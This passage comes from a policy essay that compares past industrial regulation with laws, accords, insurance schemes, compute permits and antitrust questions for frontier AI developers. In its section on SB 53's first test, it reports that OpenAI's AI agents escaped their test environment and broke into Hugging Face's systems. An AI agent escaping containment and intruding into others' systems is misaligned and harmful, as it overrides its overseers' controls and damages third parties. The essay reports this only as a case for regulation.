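The comparison has limits. Petrol does the same damage to the climate whoever burns it, but the harm from an AI model depends on what people do with it, so some rules still have to apply to users. A refinery can also pass on the tax without changing how it works, and drivers respond by driving less or buying smaller cars. A developer has to change its own conduct, which gives it more reason to resist. Three earlier rules that forced a small number of firms to change their technology show how firms can resist.

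### The five companies that made CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

Substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans already existed, some of them cheaper, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Chemists knew of promising compounds for refrigerators and car air conditioners, but nobody made them in quantity or had finished testing them for toxicity. DuPont worked on them in the late 1970s and shelved most of the work around 1980, when more rules looked unlikely. Producers and their customers formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which argued that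 the science was too uncertain to justify further limits.

DuPont knew better than any regulator how far its research on CFC substitutes had got and what was holding it back. In 1986 it said they could be on sale in about five years if customers had a reason to pay more for them. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in September 1987, gave customers that reason by requiring industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive still refused three senators' request to stop producing CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning, the company announced that it would phase them out. Industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

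The limits hurt the producers less than they had feared. Scarcity raised the price of the CFCs they could still sell, and Congress began taxing the chemicals in 1990, partly to recover that windfall. The same companies were also in the best position to sell the replacements. By contrast, a safety measure seldom gives a frontier AI developer a new product to sell.

### Scrubbers at power plants

American power plants were the main source of the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. When the federal government set limits for new plants in 1971, early scrubbers were available but clogged, corroded and broke down. Utilities could instead burn low-sulphur coal, most of which came from the West. American Electric Power, one of the largest utilities, ran a national advertising campaign against scrubbers in 1974.

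In 1979, the government required new coal plants to remove 70 to 90 per cent of the sulphur from their exhaust, so even plants burning low-sulphur coal needed scrubbers. Miners of high-sulphur coal in the East had lobbied for this approach because it removed their customers' reason to buy low-sulphur western coal. The rule did not apply to existing plants, so it also gave utilities a reason to keep old, dirty plants running.

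The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 instead limited utilities' total sulfur dioxide emissions to about half the 1980 level and gave each utility tradable allowances. The first phase, which began in 1995, covered 263 generating units at 110 plants. A utility could install a scrubber, change its coal or buy allowances from a company that had cut its emissions more than required.

Utilities knew what each option would cost at each plant, and the government did not. Forecasts made before the scheme began put the price of an allowance at several hundred dollars a ton, but in early 1996 it was about $70. More than half of the first reductions came from low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper to move by rail. The scheme was also easy to enforce. Every smokestack had a continuous monitor, and a utility that exceeded its allowances paid a penalty of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation, which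 was more than twenty times the early 1996 price of an allowance.

### The carmakers' quota

In January 1990, General Motors showed a prototype electric car. That September, California required the seven largest carmakers in its market to ensure that zero-emission vehicles made up 2 per cent of their sales in the state by 1998 and 10 per cent by 2003. No company then sold an electric car that could match a petrol car on price or range.

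The carmakers and the oil industry resisted, saying that batteries would not be ready in time and that few people would buy the cars. The carmakers knew their own battery costs, and the state could not check how hard they were trying. California appointed a panel of battery experts, which largely agreed that the batteries would not be ready by 1998, and in 1996 the state dropped the early quotas. General Motors leased about 1,100 of its electric cars, then took them back and crushed most of them. After more lawsuits, California rewrote the rule in 2003 to accept other kinds of clean car.

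The quota achieved more after lithium-ion batteries became much cheaper. Carmakers that missed their targets could buy credits from those that exceeded them, and Tesla, founded after the rule began, was a major seller. In 2024, Tesla earned about $2.8 billion from regulatory credits of all kinds. In June 2025, Congress revoked California's permission to enforce its newest quotas, and the state sued.

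The companies' complaints were an unreliable guide across the three industries. Electricity companies feared costs that never arrived, whereas carmakers were right about the batteries of 1998. A regulator therefore needs a way to check such complaints, such as a monitor, a market price or a panel of specialists. Checking is harder for AI regulators, because deception is much harder to measure than sulphur in a chimney.

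Legal requirements can also discourage companies from showing what they can do. General Motors displayed a prototype electric car, and regulators imposed a quota within the year. A developer that proves an expensive safety measure works may likewise expect regulators to require it, which gives the developer a reason not to disclose the result.

### Four laws for frontier developers

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt at such a law in the United States. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and to be able to shut their models down, and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

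*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares SB 53 with later laws up to June 2026. The table lists four of them.

| Law | When it applies | Models or companies covered | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used it | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
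| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Frontier developers and their evaluators | Required | As in California |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or ones the EU's AI Office designates | Expected under the code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

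All four require a developer to assess the risks of its models and explain how it reduces them, and the American laws require it to publish a safety framework. They differ more on what counts as a serious risk. The American laws focus on catastrophes, which they define as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

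The penalties differ even more. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July, Reuters reported that Anthropic had revenue of $65 billion, and 3 per cent of that is almost $2 billion.

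In the two-developer example, a company gains $50 million a year by declining a safety measure. To outweigh that gain, the company would have to expect fifty separate maximum penalties a year under California's scale, but only a 3 per cent chance of the maximum fine under the EU's. A California case could still hurt a company's reputation, but the fine alone is small compared with the cost of even one day's delay to a major model.

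### Publishing a promise or adopting a measure

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do rather than adopt particular measures. The title of *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, sums up the law's approach: companies choose their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The phrase comes from a working group that Newsom convened after his veto. Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that he had based his amendments on the group's recommendations.

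In September 2026, California passed a law that requires specific features in companion chatbots. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, a companion chatbot must by default limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings, and an inspector could check them quickly. By contrast, no American frontier AI law requires a developer to run a misuse filter or specifies how many attacks the filter must stop.

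SB 53 does contain one partial duty to adopt. A company that breaks the commitments in its own framework can face a fine, according to *Respaldada por Anthropic*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. A voluntary promise is therefore binding for as long as it stays in the framework, but the company can amend the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, almost two months after the law took effect. The fine also makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, because it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise of a filter that stops 95 per cent of a standard set of attacks.

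Disclosure can still lead to adoption. Employees, journalists and investors can ask why a company lacks something that its rivals have described, and a later law can turn the best published practice into a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the 25 per cent tax credit, proposes such a law in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's framework, drawing on what the leading companies already do, and raise them at fixed intervals. ARI argues that the state laws have so far not guaranteed that a framework is any good.

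### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53's first prominent test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California decided that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

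The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the decision. It mostly covers events that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe, so an intrusion that hurt nobody could easily fall outside it. The EU's code fits such an incident better because it sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The high reporting threshold is a weakness in a law meant to produce evidence. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a regulator who hears only about disasters learns slowly. The public knows about the Hugging Face attack because the companies involved disclosed it. A lower threshold would bring in more trivial reports, but there are so few developers that an office could read them all.

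The federal government has meanwhile dealt with individual companies directly. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. An executive order the same month asked developers to give the government early access to their models but did not require it. ARI says the administration now regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. This is possible because there are only a few firms, so an official can settle a case with a phone call. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't prepare to meet them or tell whether its rivals had to meet them too.

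### Regulating the company instead of the model

The American laws use a model's training computation to decide who is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this is a mistake. They would regulate the large company that develops the models and take all of its conduct into account.

They argue, in part, that training computation is becoming a worse guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved largely through later training and by reasoning longer before it answered. The smaller o1-mini did better than many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

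Computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and someone has to decide whether to include that extra computing in the total. A developer close to the threshold will prefer a count that stays below it, and outsiders can't easily check. CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026 and concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, while Brookings estimated five to eight companies.

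Lawmakers could instead regulate any model that shows dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer could then avoid the law by not looking for those abilities. Williams and Freund worried about the same incentive in Anthropic's old policy, but here a law would create it.

Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, miss an employee sabotaging its monitoring, or set dozens of small models to work together. The Hugging Face attack supports this part of the argument, because the failure lay as much in how OpenAI ran and contained its agents as in the model.

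Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become unsafe overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the requirements to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. Accountants already track spending, and the list of companies above $1 billion changes more slowly than the list of powerful models.

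Spending is also an imperfect sign of danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on its R1 model, although the research that led to it cost much more. A $1 billion threshold could miss such a company, and lawyers could argue about which research counts, as they would for a safety tax credit. A test that combines measures is harder to escape. The state laws already add revenue to computation, and ARI would cover companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. ARI would also apply its safety standards to models that a developer uses only internally. Lawmakers can therefore use a model threshold to decide which companies are covered and still write duties that apply to the whole company.

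### Tradable permits for computing

The 1990 sulphur programme let companies trade emission allowances, and some people would like a similar system for AI. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph), an article for the World Economic Forum, describes a system in which a regulator would limit the total computing that developers may use for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need permits to cover their runs and could buy them from one another. An independent evaluation would set a multiplier, so a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

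Suppose one permit covers 10²⁵ operations and costs $5 million (the figures and multipliers here are invented). Developers A and B each plan a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 20 permits before any multiplier. A has good safeguards, so its multiplier is 0.8 and it needs 16 permits, costing $80 million. B has poor safeguards, so its multiplier is 1.5 and it needs 30, costing $150 million. B could save $70 million by matching A's safeguards, enough to pay for the $60 million safety measure in the earlier example.

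This incentive can disappear if governments issue too many permits, as they did at first in the EU's carbon market, where the price crashed. If the price of a computing permit fell to $500,000, B would save only $7 million by improving its poor safeguards and would leave them as they are. Christoph points out that emissions under the EU scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent, after regulators tightened the limit.

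In a market with five buyers, OpenAI or Google could also buy more permits than it needed to keep a rival from training its next model. The EU's scheme has about 10,000 power plants and factories, so none of them can affect the price much. A fixed fee, multiplied by the same safety score, would give B the same reason to improve and leave no permits to hoard. But a fee would not limit total computing, and that limit might be the main attraction of permits for anyone who wants to slow the race.

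Christoph qualifies the analogy, writing that "Compute is not harm". Unlike two tonnes of carbon dioxide, two training runs of the same size can differ greatly in danger, so the comparison depends on the multiplier. He also warns that developers could split their work into smaller runs. Cloud companies track computing by the hour, as he notes, but the total is easier to measure than the share that belongs to one training run, which raises the same counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

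### Making developers buy insurance

Companies take too little care when an accident could cost more than they own. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $0.5 billion. A safety measure that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, but the developer would not adopt it because it would save only $0.25 billion.

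Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, since a court can't collect money the company doesn't have. If the law made the developer insure itself against the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year, and the measure would cut that to $2.5 billion. The developer would adopt the measure to save money, without any official having to choose it.

Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for the accident. Trout calls the balance between this carelessness and insurers' efforts to reduce losses the "net regulatory effect", which is positive when the insurers' efforts have the larger effect. Insurers can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or leave them to pay part of each loss. But they have also underpriced risks to win business and rewarded customers for filling in forms.

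Trout thinks insurance works best against catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, because market penalties for those are weakest. He therefore proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risk. Developers could meet the requirement through a mutual, but not through an insurer owned by a single developer, because that developer would be paying premiums to its own subsidiary.

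American nuclear law offers a precedent for shared liability. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. A similar arrangement among AI developers would mean that one developer's refusal to adopt a safety practice put the other four at financial risk, and those four know better than any official what good practice looks like.

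The sums for AI may be too large, however. In the example above, the safety measure is worth adopting only if the developer stands to lose more than $200 billion in an accident, so it would need over $150 billion of insurance on top of its own $50 billion. That much insurance is more than nine times what the whole nuclear arrangement provides. Insurers also normally set prices from many past claims, but there are only about five frontier AI developers to insure and no catastrophic claims so far. A mutual could inspect its members instead, but the accuracy of its premiums would depend on its inspectors' judgement. Even a premium that is too low would make developers pay something for a risk they can now ignore.

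### Three objections

Legal requirements may lock in an immature technique. The 1979 scrubber rule did this by requiring the same solution at every new coal plant. AI techniques change much faster than scrubbers did. If a law had required the filter design Anthropic published in 2025, developers could not have switched to the far cheaper one that followed a year later. *Trust but Verify* adds that early rules can entrench policies that don't work, although waiting leaves people exposed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, concludes that required transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

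A law can avoid most of the problem by requiring a result and letting firms choose the method, as the 1990 sulphur programme did. A rule requiring filters to stop a given share of a standard set of attacks would have let developers switch to the cheaper design at once. Nobody can yet measure some dangers, such as deception, so for these lawmakers have little choice but to require tests and disclosure first.

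They can also plan for mistakes. Metcalf and Weisbach faced the same problem with a carbon tax, whose rate should change as scientists learn more. They suggested having an expert agency set the rate, or using a schedule that forces Congress to reconsider it, for example by letting the tax expire. ARI's proposal similarly ends after nine years unless Congress renews it. But it would never let the minimum standard fall below its previous level, which could preserve an early mistake. California had to retreat on electric cars in 1996, and an AI regulator may need the freedom to do the same.

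Requirements may also protect the companies they bind from smaller competitors. Suppose that complying costs $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion, but a fifth of revenue for a start-up that earns $50 million. The usual solution is to exempt small companies, as the $500 million revenue threshold does. This works as long as small companies are less dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one reason he gave was that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones.

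Limits on CFCs favoured the existing producers, but California's quota for zero-emission cars helped a newcomer, Tesla, because it rewarded companies that did better than required. An AI rule could likewise give credit to start-ups whose safety techniques the large developers adopt.

The best-supported objection is that the regulated firms help write their own rules. A few large companies can organise more easily than millions of households. Eight members of Congress from California intervened against SB 1047, as Pho recounts. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 too. Legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects when they report dangers, according to *California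 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those resembling existing industry practice passed.

Some company influence is useful. DuPont helped governments by stating that substitutes were about five years away, and developers know more than anyone else about their models. A company may also support a law because it binds its rivals, as a developer in the two-developer example should. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and asked for more detail about safety tests in future, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* and another article in La Nación. But companies don't always get their way. The Illinois law, for example, kept the requirement for outside evaluation.

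ARI argues that developers should advise on standards but never write them, and that the regulator should not simply average what companies already do. That takes officials who can judge the advice, but few people have the expertise, and some of them move between government and industry. *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on how to carry out SB 53, lists one contributor who now works at Anthropic, another who has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and a third, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for regulating companies and now works at OpenAI. Such moves don't make the advice wrong, but a government that relied on it alone couldn't tell whether it was. ARI would therefore have the government hire its own examiners, using special authority to pay them more, and have them always do some of the examinations, even if private evaluators could one day do them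 all.

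## Agreements among developers, and checking that they are kept

Frontier developers could also agree among themselves to adopt a safety measure, without waiting for a legislature. In the earlier example of two developers, each gains $20 million a year if both adopt the measure, but neither will adopt it alone. If each could rely on the other's promise, both would adopt it without a subsidy or a fine.

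Five developers can make such a bargain because so few parties have to negotiate. They form ten pairs, whereas a million households form about 500 billion. A household could not collect promises from all the others before buying solar panels, but it doesn't need them, because the panels lower its electricity bill whatever the others do.

### When small groups cooperate

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a group provides something all its members share, each member's part of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. In a small group, one member may gain so much that it is willing to pay the whole cost. In the earlier example, $100 million of research would save each of five developers $35 million. If one much larger developer would save $110 million, it would do the research alone, and the other four would get the results free. Olson noticed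 that the largest members of small groups often pay more than their share for this reason.

A small group may provide a shared benefit even when no member gains enough to provide it alone, because members notice when one of them stops contributing. Olson argued that members of a large group, where nobody notices, will contribute only if someone compels them or gives them a private reward, which he called a selective incentive.

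Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes something like a selective incentive among AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible in a field where a few companies compete for the same researchers.

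Later experiments suggest that five may already be a large number for silent cooperation. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, participants acted as rival firms choosing how much to produce. All the firms would have earned more if they had all limited production, but each could earn even more by producing extra while the others held back. Pairs sometimes cooperated, but groups of four or five did not. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Fonseca and Normann let some groups of two to eight firms talk to each other. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Laboratory games may not predict how real companies behave, but these results suggest that five AI developers would need to talk to cooperate on safety. Competition law tries to suppress this same ability to cooperate, because firms can use it to fix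 prices.

Larger groups can cooperate too. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described fishing, grazing and irrigation communities, some with thousands of members, that had managed a shared resource for generations. The successful ones generally monitored their members and punished a first offence lightly.

Watching matters because a broken promise is profitable until someone finds out. In the two-developer example, secretly dropping the measure earns a company an extra $50 million a year until its rival responds and costs it $20 million a year afterwards, so cheating pays only if

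50T > 20(H − T)

where T is the time in years before the rival finds out, and H is the number of years ahead the company is planning. In other words, cheating pays if T is more than two-sevenths of H. A company that expects the AI race to be over in two years would gain by cheating if it could hide this for about seven months. If its rival would know within three months, cheating would lose it $22.5 million over the two years.

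### What the developers have promised

In July 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised, among other things, to have inside and outside experts test models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

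The companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further on paper, agreeing to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In its statement on the Paris summit the following February, Anthropic welcomed commitments by more than 16 companies to follow safety plans, but also wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans.

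The next important promise came from a single company, Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. He also proposed that industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, whose access Nolan (2026) described as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei reported by the end of November that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

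One company made a public pledge and another copied it. Five companies can copy each other's promises quickly, which a million households could not do. But no contract links the two pledges, so either company can withdraw as easily as it joined.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They include all five developers in Epoch AI's table of computing capacity, so a one-page document was enough to cover every large American developer. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing, although both companies sell other developers' models through their cloud services.

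Each signatory agreed to four layers of checks. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses it. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

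Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. According to extracts of the accord in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, lawmakers may later turn these steps into law.

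The first deadlines were set on 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The four deadlines in the table come from the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The last column is an estimate of what an outsider could confirm from public information.

| What the companies agreed to do | Deadline | What an outsider could confirm |
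|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | That a contract exists |
| Announce a process for controlling how models behave, including unexpected access to other systems | 31 December 2026 | That the company has made an announcement |
| Have minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
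| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | That the committee met, if the company says so |

Reports differ on how firm these deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor's original report, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes them as dates for the goals of a "nonbinding accord". The White House's wording supports Semafor's description, especially on the board committee, since a company can aim to hold a meeting and then not hold it. Still, a dated promise to hire an auditor is better than most earlier promises, because on 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name.

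The Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace a day after the deadlines, are much harder to check. King Charles had brought AI executives together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions that produced ten principles. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that took part. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans should make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty. The principles also support international agreement on red lines, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or copies itself without permission.

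LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none has formally signed, and that the principles have no enforcement and no reporting requirement. The foundation did not intend them as a system of regulation. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering said that engineers would have to turn them into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Until someone does that, an auditor has nothing to test. The principles may be mainly useful in diplomacy. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and he could use some of their language, which the companies have already accepted.

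Developers also make separate promises to governments. In May 2026, the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The executive order that followed in June asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. For the imaginary developer that expected a new model to bring in $30 million a week, the shorter period would cut the maximum cost of waiting from about $386 million to $129 million. Developers are more likely to volunteer for the shorter review, but it gives testers a third of the time.

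### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani graded sixteen companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They wrote a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent.

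The companies did worst on their commitment to protect model parameters from theft. The average score was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. Such theft is one of the more serious dangers, since a thief who has the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its parameters, because the researchers could credit only what companies disclosed. A company may say little about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some of the sixteen, such as Salesforce and Adobe, are not frontier developers and may have had little to report. The study is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about safety. It does show that for most of these companies, two years after the first promises, the public could not tell whether they had kept an important one. Wang and colleagues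 recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their public commitments, in a way that others can verify.

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because a company either publishes a framework or doesn't. The eight missing frameworks are clear breaches. Four of the published frameworks set no conditions for halting development, so they also fall short of the promise not to develop models with intolerable risks.

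Vague wording makes other breaches hard to establish. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the model's first safety document weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The commitments included transparency but set no deadline for publishing a safety report. If reports had been due by the day of release, the two dates would have been enough to establish a breach.

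### Rivals who agree to hold back a product

A joint agreement to delay dangerous models might do more for safety than any of these promises, but it could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets as illegal per se, which means a good purpose is no defense. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Price-fixers can go to prison, and the victims of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

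Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers a scheme in which each developer would tell the others when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would then stop developing that type of model until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety step available, but a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less.

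He finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, so the Sherman Act's ban on agreements would not apply. But assisting the other project would presumably require its consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement. This also helps explain the form of the September 2026 pledges, since Anthropic could admit evaluators and OpenAI could follow without the two companies agreeing on anything.

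Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. Developers can run joint safety tests, report incidents to one another, exchange safety methods and write open technical standards, and a court would probably judge such work by the rule of reason if it were done in good faith. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. They used only models already on sale, and Felstead suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would bring more scrutiny.

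The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to projects that qualify, and it limits damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause.

A promise by all five developers to run a misuse filter seems closer to a technical standard than to a pause, since each could still sell as much as it liked. A promise that every model will wait three weeks for an outside test is harder to classify, because it delays products but applies equally to everyone and has a purpose that customers can understand. Companies with cautious lawyers may avoid even legally defensible cooperation, because an investigation is expensive whatever its result.

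Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could amend the research act to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, through an open, time-limited process that is subject to review. It could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could restore their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. Developers could meanwhile ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, though Felstead considers this route more burdensome.

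Amodei's proposal has attracted the most attention. In a September essay, he asked for an antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, but eleven weeks later there were still no new laws (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, reprinted from Axios). Amodei turned to legislation in his second essay, and he now wants Congress to consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. If a law required the pause, companies would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with their rivals, which should remove most of the antitrust problem.

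The request for a waiver drew criticism from left and right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would help Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race he proposes to slow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September that each company should take responsibility for its own products, without a coordinated pause. He also has an interest in the matter, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race.

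The critics are right that a joint pause could preserve the leaders' positions and keep prices high. Customers would find it difficult to tell whether a pause was meant for safety or profit, but the terms of the agreement would be good evidence of its purpose. A pause would be of little use to a cartel if it held back the leading company at least as much as the others, ended when the model passed a published test, and left each company free to set its own prices. Felstead's narrow exemption could require all three terms, and that government officials be present when the companies talk.

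### What a meter does for solar power

Anyone who pays for solar power can easily check that they are getting it. The Flemish certificates depended on metered output, so a family with shaded panels earned less, and a family that never connected its panels earned nothing.

No meter can count the catastrophes that a safety measure prevents. In the earlier example, a developer has a 98 per cent chance of getting through a year safely without the measure and a 99.8 per cent chance with it. A safe year is therefore almost no evidence that the developer is using the measure, so somebody has to check directly.

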